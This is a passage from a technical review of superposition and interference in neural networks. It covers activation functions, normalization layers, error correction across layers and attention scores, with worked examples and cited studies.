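The size of the effect also depends on how much text each input covers. Larger blocks contain more active words and stronger shared patterns, so a linear decoder could reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. Features at a single position in a language model may be sparser than words in a block of 20 paragraphs, so interference may help less there.

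### Why the network still needs a ReLU

Related words often appear without the word they help to recover. For example, many texts mention December but not Christmas. If the features do not fit exactly into $m$ dimensions, these contexts can produce false detections. The ReLU and a negative bias suppress these false detections, as described in the earlier section on thresholds.

For example, suppose a word contributes 0.8 to its own readout, its usual context contributes another 0.8, and the bias is $-0.7$. Together, the word and its context give an output of 0.9, but either one alone gives only 0.1. If neither is present, the sum is $-0.7$, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output is therefore large only when the word appears in its usual context, and it is too small when the word appears in an unusual one. Prieto and colleagues observed this pattern for "Christmas".

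The arrangement of the months also prevents some false detections. "December" raises the readout for "Christmas", but when all twelve months appear, their contributions to that readout nearly cancel.

### Why weight decay favors shared directions

Networks that filter out interference need feature directions with lengths close to 1, so their squared weights add up to roughly the number of stored features, which can be as high as $d$. For a linear projection onto $m$ dimensions, the sum is only $m$. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is 200 for the projection and can be as high as about 10,000 for a network that filters out interference. Weight decay therefore favors the projection when the data are correlated enough for the projection to reconstruct them well.

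Liu and colleagues varied weight decay in a toy model with 1,000 independent features. Strong weight decay made the network drop features, while weak or negative weight decay led it to store nearly all of them. In that model, shorter directions reduced the signal, and because the features were independent, there were no correlated features to make up for the loss.

A penalty on the squared weights also weakens the projection, as Kunin and colleagues showed for linear networks. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights in a tied network, the network shrinks the input's component along a principal direction with variance $v$ to $1 - \lambda/(2v)$ of its size, and drops the component if $v$ is below $\lambda/2$. When two features always agree, their shared direction has twice the variance of either feature, so it survives a penalty up to twice as strong as either feature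 would alone.

### Other explanations for circles

Before this work, Mendel (2024), in *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that superposition could not explain why language models arrange days and months in order around a circle. If features overlapped only because space is limited, it should not matter which ones overlap. Commenters disagreed about whether correlations would sufficiently explain the arrangement, since a full list of correlations already contains almost all of the geometry. The experiments with Wikipedia text show that a network can produce such a circle just by compressing correlated features that each have a single direction.

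Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle without referring to interference. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the interval between them, and the researchers prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics form circles. Their predictions match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of language models.

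The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared. Many other words vary with the season, and their links to the months are enough to preserve the order. A circle therefore reflects the statistics of the whole vocabulary, but does not by itself show that interference between months improves a network's output.

Some circles do not require correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add pairs of uncorrelated numbers modulo 113. The network still arranged the numbers in circles because it used their sines and cosines in the calculation. Keeping only the directions that carried these values lowered accuracy from 100 to 94 percent, while removing those directions lowered it to 3 percent.

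### What remains of the linear result

Under Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, correlated features are a clear exception to Elhage and colleagues' claim that superposition is never optimal in a linear model. A linear decoder can recover all of the correlated features even when their directions overlap and they outnumber the dimensions. By this definition, principal component analysis counts as a form of superposition.

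The rank limit from the earlier proof still applies. Correlations let more than $m$ features share $m$ directions, but they do not add directions, so the network loses all variation along the remaining principal directions.

Whether this counts as storing more features depends partly on the definition. In the example with two equal features, the layer contains only one number, and no later layer could change one feature without changing the other. Shi and colleagues note that a method designed to find separate directions might treat such merging as a failure.

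The ReLU was still essential for most words in the Wikipedia experiments. In a network with 800 dimensions and a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The words in the linear group were the most frequent ones, and there were fewer of them than dimensions. Some may also have had nearly orthogonal directions, since any nonzero overlap meets the definition.

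## Activation functions and normalization layers

Most of the networks described so far apply a ReLU to each readout. Current language models usually use smoother activation functions, and they rescale each activation vector before the next layer uses it. Both choices affect how much interference gets through. To filter interference, a network has to make small unwanted readouts much smaller relative to large wanted ones.

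### Small and large readouts

Two common smooth functions, GELU and SiLU, multiply the readout $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with $x$. In GELU the factor is $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. In SiLU it is the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Both functions approach zero for very negative inputs and approach $x$ for large positive ones, as *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) notes.

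Many language models use gated units, which take two readouts of the same vector and multiply them after applying a nonlinear function to one:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(v \cdot h) .$$

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists this version, SwiGLU, among the most popular gated functions in modern large models.

The table gives each function's output for three readouts. The last column gives the sum of the squared false outputs of the four inactive features when the function is applied to the pentagon with one active feature of value 1. The outputs are computed without biases and rescaled so that the active feature returns 1 before the false outputs are squared.

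| Function | Formula | Output for 0.1 | Output for −0.3 | Output for 1 | Pentagon error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ | 0.100 | −0.300 | 1 | 1.500 |
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 0.100 | 0 | 1 | 0.191 |
| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | 0.054 | −0.115 | 0.841 | 0.185 |
| SiLU | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | 0.052 | −0.128 | 0.731 | 0.351 |
| tanh | $(e^x - e^{-x})/(e^x + e^{-x})$ | 0.100 | −0.291 | 0.762 | 1.853 |
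| Squared ReLU | $\max(0, x)^2$ | 0.010 | 0 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Quadratic | $x^2$ | 0.010 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Gated, both readouts equal to $x$ | $x^2 \sigma(x)$ | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.731 | 0.164 |

GELU and SiLU remove negative interference only partly. SiLU's output is negative for every negative input, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) points out. Near zero, both functions are roughly $x/2$, so they pass small readouts of either sign almost linearly.

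But these negative outputs are bounded. SiLU never falls below about $-0.278$, its minimum, which it reaches near $x = -1.278$ according to *Hyperparameter selection for equation learning with biologically-informed neural networks* (2026). GELU's minimum is about $-0.17$. A network can therefore make the negative outputs negligible by using larger weights. Multiplying all the pentagon's readouts by 5 before applying the function reduces the error to 0.168 for GELU and 0.132 for SiLU. Both are lower than ReLU's 0.191, which is the same at any scale. With large enough weights, the smooth functions remove most negative interference and slightly weaken small positive readouts.

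The tanh function is the worst in the table at filtering out interference. It passes small readouts almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so interference grows relative to the signal. It also treats positive and negative readouts symmetrically, so negative interference adds to the error too.

With a bias and larger weights, though, tanh can act as a switch. The function $\tfrac12 [1 + \tanh(5(x - 0.5))]$ gives about 0.0003 for a readout of $-0.3$, 0.02 for 0.1, 0.99 for 1 and nearly 1 for 1.3. Like the earlier combination of two ReLU neurons, it can therefore correct simultaneous interference, but only between on/off features.

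Squaring suppresses small readouts much more than large ones. A squared ReLU reduces a false readout of 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves a correct readout of 1 unchanged, but it also reduces a true value of 0.5 to 0.25. A quadratic unit also gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so in the pentagon it turns the readout of $-0.809$ on each far-side feature into a false output of 0.65.

If both parts of a gated unit read the same direction, the unit behaves like a smooth version of the squared ReLU. The two parts can also read different directions, so that one detects a feature and the other estimates its strength, much as in the gated sparse autoencoders described earlier. With a value readout of 1, a gate readout of $-5$ gives an output of about $-0.03$, while a gate readout of 5 gives about 5. But when the gate is open, it multiplies interference in the value readout by the same factor as the signal.

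### Comparisons in toy models

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' toy-model paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function". Sachan took this to suggest that some functions lead to more polysemanticity than others.

The full results in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* were more mixed. Quadratic, ReLU and GELU networks gave phase diagrams of the same general shape on the task of computing a single number. But Scherlis and colleagues changed the activation function in that task's target as well as in the network, so the GELU network had to compute something different from the ReLU network. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the activation function. The copying task is a cleaner test because its target stays the same.

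The two tasks also led to different arrangements of features. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any arrangement that uses all the available capacity divides the features into blocks at right angles to each other. The ReLU copying model often forms many small blocks, such as antipodal pairs, whereas their quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions into one large block.

Within a block, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction. A large block can divide its capacity among features in any proportion, but that division fixes their relative lengths. Each small block can have its own scale, but the capacities in every block must add up to a whole number of dimensions. The quadratic model's best solution already has lengths that match its capacities, so it gains nothing from small blocks. We can't attribute the difference between the two models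 to the activation function alone, because their tasks also differ.

Block size also affects how easy the neurons are to interpret. If the blocks are small, a suitable rotation gives neurons that each respond to only a few features, but neurons in a large block respond to many features however the layer is rotated.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner give the clearest theoretical evidence that the choice of activation function matters. In their model, higher odd powers increase the possible gain from superposition when features are rare enough. They also prove a limit that holds for any activation function. For example, if active values are normally distributed, no function can reduce the loss by more than order $m$ compared with always outputting zero.

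The limit exists because the outputs depend on only $m$ numbers, and even a decoder that knew which features were active could recover only a limited amount of the signal from those numbers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds the highly structured directions used in their proof, so trained networks may gain less from steep functions than the theory allows.

Two studies from 2026 compared activation functions in networks trained on arithmetic, but neither measured interference. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Networks with ReLU, GELU, SiLU and quadratic functions learned essentially the same algorithm, but networks with tanh did not.

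*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) replaced GELU with SiLU in the gated units of small transformers on three tasks, with five training runs per setting. Accuracy was similar, except that one SiLU run failed to learn modular addition. With both functions, the models spread the periodic patterns used for addition over many neurons to almost the same degree. These results suggest that the choice between GELU and SiLU matters little on such tasks, but the inputs were not the rare, independent features for which superposition helps most.

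### SoLU

The functions above act on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition with a function that makes neurons compete. GELU is close to $x\,\sigma(1.7x)$, and they replaced the sigmoid with a softmax taken over all the neurons in a layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \, \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} .$$

SoLU multiplies each input by its softmax factor. These factors are positive and add up to 1, and larger inputs get disproportionately large factors. With four neurons, an isolated large value stays mostly intact, so $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. Four equal values suppress each other, so $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. SoLU turns $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ into about $(1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02)$, which nearly removes the small values but also roughly halves the two large ones because they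 suppress each other.

SoLU favors features that have a neuron to themselves, because it suppresses the many moderate values that a feature spread over many neurons produces. It also sharply reduces small interference on other neurons relative to a strong signal. In the last example, the small values drop from 25 percent of the large ones to about 1 percent.

*Softmax Linear Units* tested SoLU in language models with between 1 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it reduced performance to that of a model 30 to 50 percent smaller, and larger models lost more. We would expect this loss if ordinary models relied on superposition, though other effects of the function, such as poorly scaled activations, could also explain it.

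Adding layer normalization after SoLU removed this performance penalty. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To test interpretability, some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one to two minutes on each neuron, reading passages that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule seemed to explain at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

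In models with up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42 and 33 percent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test. It considers only strong activations, but a neuron that responds strongly to one feature can respond weakly to many others. The test therefore could not detect interference in small activations, where the LayerNorm may have let it through.

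### How LayerNorm may restore suppressed features

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift, which the example below omits. The table shows what SoLU and LayerNorm do to three inputs with eight neurons.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| One 4, seven 0s | 3.55 and 0 | 2.65 and −0.38 |
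| Four 2s, four 0s | 0.44 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| One 4, four 2s, three 0s | 2.51, 0.17 and 0 | 2.63, −0.29 and −0.50 |

The first two inputs, an isolated value and a spread-out pattern, both have length 4. SoLU reduces their lengths to 3.55 and 0.88 respectively, but LayerNorm then rescales both to 2.83. The spread-out feature therefore reaches the next layer as strongly as the isolated value.

When a large isolated value is also present, as in the third input, the spread-out pattern stays weak. SoLU reduces the pattern's entries from half of the isolated value to about 7 percent of it, and LayerNorm cannot reverse this because it rescales all the entries together. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate when active, while features spread over several neurons have a large effect only when no aligned feature is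 active.

LayerNorm also cancels the denominator of the softmax, which is the same for every neuron:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\,e^{x}) .$$

A model with the activation function $x e^x$ would therefore give the same outputs. Competition between neurons changes the activations that researchers examine before the LayerNorm, but not what the rest of the model receives. Small values still shrink relative to large ones because $x e^x$ grows steeply.

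Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit that description. Unrelated examples were much more common among weak activations after the LayerNorm than before it, as the hypothesis predicts. But the sorting was not blind, and it covered only one neuron.

In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the shares in the ordinary and SoLU models. LayerNorm may therefore account for part of the improvement.

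### A threshold relative to the vector's length

Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization that does not subtract the mean, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Leaving out its learned scale, it computes

$$\bar h = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\|h\|}\, h .$$

RMSNorm divides signal and interference by the same number, so it does not filter interference by itself. The learned scale multiplies each entry of $\bar h$ by a fixed number, which has the same effect as changing the next layer's weights. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is also a fixed linear step. It removes one direction, $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and typically changes the overlaps between random directions by only about $1/m$.

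The effect on interference comes from combining normalization with a fixed bias. If the next layer reads $\bar h$ along $w_i$ and has a bias of $-t$ before a ReLU, the feature's output is positive only when

$$w_i \cdot h > \frac{t}{\sqrt{m}}\, \|h\| .$$

The threshold on the original readout is now proportional to the length of the activation vector, so it rises as more features become active.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and random unit feature directions, and every active feature has the value 1. With one active feature, the vector has length 1, and RMSNorm multiplies it by about 31.6. With ten active features, the length is about 3.2, and the factor falls to about 10. The table shows the effect of adding a bias of $-5$ after the normalization.

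| Active features | Typical interference on an inactive feature, before and after RMSNorm | Active feature's readout after RMSNorm | Output after bias and ReLU | Equivalent threshold before RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 and 1 | 31.6 | 26.6 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 and 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.32 and 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.58 |

After RMSNorm, the typical interference on an inactive feature is about 1, however many features are active, so a bias of $-5$ always sets the threshold at five standard deviations. RMSNorm therefore avoids the increase in false detections described in an earlier section, which occurred when the threshold was fixed, there was no normalization, and the number of active features varied between inputs.

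However, real features become harder to detect when many are active. In this example, an active feature stays above the threshold only if fewer than about 40 features are active. A strong feature can also mask a weak one. If one feature has a value of 10 and another has a value of 1, the weaker one's readout after RMSNorm is only about 3.1, and the bias removes it.

Normalization also discards the vector's overall size. A feature active on its own produces the same normalized vector whether its value is 0.1 or 1. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and reports that it affects the attention and feed-forward layers in nearly all the open models it analyzed. A network can preserve some information about a feature's strength by including a component of constant size in every vector, because a stronger feature is then larger relative to that component.

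A large constant component would also make the threshold less adaptive. If every vector in the example contained a fixed component of length 10, at right angles to the features, the total length would be about 10.05 with one active feature and 10.5 with ten, so the threshold would hardly change. How much normalization helps in a real model therefore depends on whether the vector's length varies with the number of active features.

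### SoLU and normalization in small vision models

Few experiments have directly tested how normalization affects interference. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*. They added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to several small image classifiers, just before each block's output is added back to its input. They reasoned that suppressing interference with SoLU should reduce accuracy more in networks that rely on interference.

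Most experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. To make the comparison fairer, Hollard and colleagues put the building blocks of the different classifiers into the same overall network. They also switched some blocks between LayerNorm and BatchNorm, which normalizes each channel using statistics from many images.

| Type of block | Normalization in the block | Loss of accuracy with SoLU |
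|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | BatchNorm | nearly 50% |
| MobileNetV2 and V3 style | LayerNorm | 17% |
| MobileNeXt | BatchNorm | 42% |
| MobileNeXt | LayerNorm | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | BatchNorm | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | LayerNorm | about 1% |

LayerNorm reduced the loss in all three designs, but the design also mattered. Hollard and colleagues conclude that BatchNorm amplifies interference. Unlike LayerNorm, BatchNorm normally uses fixed statistics after training. It therefore rescales every input in the same way, so a later bias does not become a threshold relative to the current vector's length.

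The experiment does not show that this difference explains the results. SoLU suppresses any feature spread over many channels, even one orthogonal to all the others, so a loss of accuracy does not directly measure interference. Hollard and colleagues also measured overlap between the channels' activations on images, not between known feature directions. In MobileNetV3, these activations were mostly close to orthogonal without SoLU and more aligned when it was used, although SoLU was supposed to reduce interference.

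## Keeping interference from building up across layers

Any interference that an activation function lets through becomes part of the next layer's input. The toy model avoids this problem because it stores and reads its features only once. In a deep network, each layer reads slightly wrong values, computes new features from them and stores the results along overlapping directions, which adds new interference.

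### How errors grow

Let $e_\ell$ be the largest error on any feature's readout after layer $\ell$. Computing new features from these readouts multiplies the error by some factor $g$. For example, a feature that adds two readouts can have twice the error of either one. Storing the new features then adds interference of size $c$, so in the worst case

$$e_{\ell+1} = g\,e_\ell + c .$$

The error grows steadily if $g$ is 1 and exponentially if $g$ is larger. Errors with random signs partly cancel but still accumulate.

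Now suppose that the features are either 0 or 1 and that each layer rounds its results before storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* uses the function

$$3\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac13) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac23)\big],$$

which gives exactly 0 below $1/3$ and exactly 1 above $2/3$. As long as $g\,e_\ell$ is less than $1/3$, rounding removes the old error completely and leaves only the new interference, $c$. The table compares the two cases for $g = 2$ and $c = 0.05$.

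| Layer | Error without rounding | Error with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0.05 |

Without rounding, an absent feature can have the same readout as a present one by layer 4. Rounding prevents this only if the new interference is small enough. With $c = 0.2$, the error would reach 0.4 before the second rounding step, which could fail.

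For continuous features, which rounding would distort, an ordinary threshold can still reset the errors on inactive features, but those on active features remain.

### The absolute-value network

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to compute with superposed features. They trained a network with 40 hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features between $-1$ and 1. An exact solution needs two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons.

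In one trained network, Elhage and colleagues found an asymmetric arrangement, in which a neuron stores two features with weights of 2 and $-1/2$. The neuron computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2),$$

and the network adds $h/2$ to the first output and $2h$ to the second. If only the second feature is active, with value $-1$, then $h = 1/2$. The second output is correctly 1, and the first receives interference of only $1/4$. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then $h = 2$. The first output is correct, but the second receives interference of 4.

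A second neuron corrects this large error by lowering the second output when the first feature is positive. If it subtracts 5, for example, the second output becomes $4 - 5 = -1$, which the final ReLU sets to zero. This turns positive interference into negative interference, which is harmless when the second feature is absent. If the second feature is also active, with value $-0.5$, the sum is $4.5 - 5 = -0.5$. The ReLU sets this to zero too, so the network misses the second feature.

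With weights of 1 and $-1$ and equal readouts, each feature would cause interference of 1 in the other's output, so both outputs would need correcting. The asymmetric arrangement concentrates the interference in one output, where a single inhibiting neuron can remove it. Elhage and colleagues found two such pairs of neurons, along with a few weights that do not fit this arrangement.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, repeated the experiment with six features. With 12 neurons, each feature affected only its own output. With fewer neurons, unrelated features both raised and lowered an output, and excitation exceeded inhibition only for the correct one. But inhibition doesn't prove superposition, because a network that computes "one or the other but not both" needs inhibition even when it has enough neurons.

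### Computing every AND at once

The absolute-value network computes one function per feature. Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan studied a larger task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. One layer must compute the logical AND of every pair of $d$ on/off features, at most $k$ of which are active. A linear readout must then recover each AND with an error below $\varepsilon$.

The simplest solution uses one neuron for each pair of features, with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$. Hänni and colleagues use fewer neurons by connecting each one to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of $-1$. A neuron then outputs zero unless at least two of its features are active. The readout for a pair averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

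Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each connects to any given feature with probability 0.05. About 25 neurons then connect to both features of a given pair. With three features active in total, the average readout for the pair is:

- 1.05 if both features are active
- 0.1 if one is active
- about 0.007 if neither is active

The bias removes the effect of single active features, and averaging dilutes the remaining false outputs.

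These averages do not depend on the number of features. Adding features only makes it more likely that some pair has an unlucky set of neurons, so the required width grows only with a power of $\log d$. But that power is high, and Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor $\log^8 d$ in the bound is about 25 billion for a million features, so the result is not very informative about networks of realistic size.

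Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every AND readable. Finding a readable AND in a trained network therefore does not show that later layers use it. Training also does not necessarily find the sparse connections used in the construction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a small model of the same task and describes the model's circuits as dense.

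### Adding layers that correct errors

Simply stacking such layers can make the error grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each one. This layer reads each feature and writes it to a random set of neurons, with weights of 1 or $-1$. Each neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number between $-2$ and 2.

The number of features this can support follows from the interference that each neuron receives. For a fixed number of active features, a layer of width $m$ connects each neuron to about $d/\sqrt{m}$ features. Nearly all of them are inactive, but each readout has an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. With random signs, the errors add up to about

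$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\sqrt{m}}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{m^{1.5}}} .$$

Rounding works only if this total stays below $1/3$, so $d$ can grow roughly in proportion to $m^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with $2L$ layers can then carry out $L$ steps of logic on about that many features, for all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs.

In follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, small changes to an activation vector often barely affected the output. This is some evidence of error correction in a real language model, though Hänni and colleagues consider it weak.

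### How many functions fit in a layer

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a limit on computation that does not apply to storage. The task is to compute an ordered list of $d'$ ANDs, and the same architecture must be able to compute any such list with suitable weights.

Distinguishing all the possible lists takes on the order of $d' \log d'$ bits. A fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights, and if each has a fixed number of bits, the width must be at least of order

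$$\sqrt{d' \log d'} .$$

A layer can therefore compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ functions of this kind, but the number of features it can store may grow exponentially with $m$. The limit holds for any activation function, even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the relevant inputs. Computing is harder because the weights must specify what to do with the features as well as where to store them.

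Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach this limit. For ANDs whose inputs appear in few other ANDs, the construction assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Each input feature adds 1 to the channel's neurons when active, and a bias of $-1$ with a ReLU leaves a signal only if both are active. The network then averages the signal over the channel and compresses the results for the next layer. Thresholds reset small false values to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1, so errors don't accumulate no matter how many of these computations are chained together.

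This construction assumes at most two active input features. For $k$ active features, the required width grows by a factor of about $k\,2^k \log d$, so the construction quickly becomes impractical. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained in the usual way.

The table summarizes the results, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Active features | Width |
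|---|---|---|
| Store $d$ features | Fixed number | $\log d$ |
| AND of every pair, separate inputs | Fixed number | $\log^8 d / \varepsilon^2$ |
| AND of every pair, superposed inputs | Fixed number | $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| Many steps of logic on $d$ features | At most $k$ | $d^{2/3} k^2$, times logarithmic factors |
| Any ordered list of $d'$ ANDs | 2 | Between $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$ and $\sqrt{d'}\log d'$ |

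The third row seems to violate the lower limit in the last row. There are about $d^2/2$ pairs, so the limit would require a width of at least order $d$, not $\sqrt{d}$. Shi and colleagues point out that the tasks differ. A network that computes every pair always computes the same function, so its weights do not have to specify a particular list of pairs.

### Many small circuits in one network

Another approach packs many small networks, called circuits, into one large network, with only a few circuits in use on any input. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) corrected an earlier proposal of this kind that had miscalculated how errors pass through several layers. In that proposal, the errors grew out of control.

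In the corrected construction, each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the largest errors occur when signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones. This is like a false detection in a single layer, except that the inactive circuit can process the false signal and pass it on to later layers.

The design in *Rotations in Superposition* spreads the signal that marks a circuit as active over six pairs of neurons. Using more pairs would force some circuits to share more than one neuron, which would make the error calculations invalid.

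### The dispute over compressed computation

All of these constructions set the weights by hand, so they do not show that training would find similar solutions. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a case where it did. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, and it achieved a lower loss than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest.

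Later that year, Bhagat and colleagues traced the improvement to a different cause. The original network stored its inputs along fixed random directions and added them to the output through a residual connection, a path that bypasses the neurons. As Shi and colleagues explain, this changed the task from computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where $M$ mixes the features slightly. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the improvement disappeared. However, each of their curves came from a single training run, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the solution the network learned.

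In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the loss in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Each feature was active with probability 0.02. The network still computed only half of the 100 features when trained on squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The best solution without superposition had about 26 times the fourth-power loss of the network trained on that loss.

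In the new solution, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. Small negative weights keep the other neurons inactive when only one feature is active. To test whether these sets identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair tested, the second feature then had the largest output.

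The exact sets matter less than how much they overlap. Hand-built networks with random sets had 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's loss. Reducing the overlaps lowered the ratio to 1.12 at best.

### Why the fourth power changes the solution

The rank limit from the linear case applies here because no ReLU follows the readout, and it explains the result with squared error. With 100 independent target values of equal variance and 50 neurons, the total squared error cannot fall below 50 times that variance. Computing half the features and ignoring the rest comes within 1 percent of this limit, so superposition could barely reduce the error further.

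The fourth power penalizes one large error far more than many small ones. Suppose one feature is active and the correct output is 1. A network that computes only half the features makes an error of 1 half the time, so its average loss is 0.5 with either exponent. Another network shares neurons between features and makes an error of 0.2 on the active feature and 0.1 on each of 50 others. Its squared errors add up to 0.54, slightly worse than the first network's loss, but its fourth-power errors add up to 0.0066.

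Fourth-power loss also explains why the trained network's outputs are too low. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated one feature at a time, each feature's output rose with its input at an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. An active feature leaks into inactive features' outputs through shared neurons, and scaling down all outputs reduces this leakage. For an input of 1, the shortfall of 0.19 adds only 0.0013 to the loss, while multiplying the leaked values by 0.81 cuts their fourth-power error by 57 percent.

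This attenuation would compound in a deeper network. Five layers with a slope of 0.81 would reduce a signal to about 35 percent of its original strength, and using larger weights to restore the signal would also restore the leakage. A threshold in the next layer could remove small leaked values, but no later layer could recover a feature that an earlier one had dropped. The fourth-power loss therefore favors small leaks, which a deep network could correct, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training with several layers would produce such corrections.

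## Interference in attention

The networks in the previous sections process one activation vector at a time. A transformer has an activation vector for each token, and its attention layers move information between these vectors. An attention layer computes a weight for each position, then uses these weights to combine information from the positions. Interference affects both steps, but only the first contains a nonlinear function that can filter it.

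### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the activation vector $h$ at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It also multiplies the vector $h'$ at each position up to and including the current one by two other matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key and a value. Queries, keys and values have far fewer entries than activation vectors. In the language model Pythia-160M, for example, an activation vector has $m = 768$ entries, and each layer has 12 heads with a head dimension of $m_h = 64$.

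The head gives each position a score, which is a scaled inner product of query and key:

$$s = \frac{(W_Q h) \cdot (W_K h')}{\sqrt{m_h}} .$$

A softmax, which SoLU also uses, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, so the queries and keys determine how much each position's value contributes. Another matrix maps the average back to $m$ entries.

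### Scores as sums over feature pairs

Suppose feature $i$ has the value $x_i$ at the current position and $y_i$ at an earlier one. Both activation vectors are sums of feature directions, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j\, S_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q w_i) \cdot (W_K w_j)}{\sqrt{m_h}} .$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this expansion, with extra terms for biases. Like an overlap, $S_{ij}$ depends only on the weights. It is one of the effective weights between features that the next section covers. A pair of features contributes to the score only if the first is active at the current position and the second is active at the earlier one.

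Induction heads help a model predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text. The wanted pair of features is "the current token is Harry" at the current position and "the previous token was Harry" at the earlier "Potter". Every other pair of active features adds interference.

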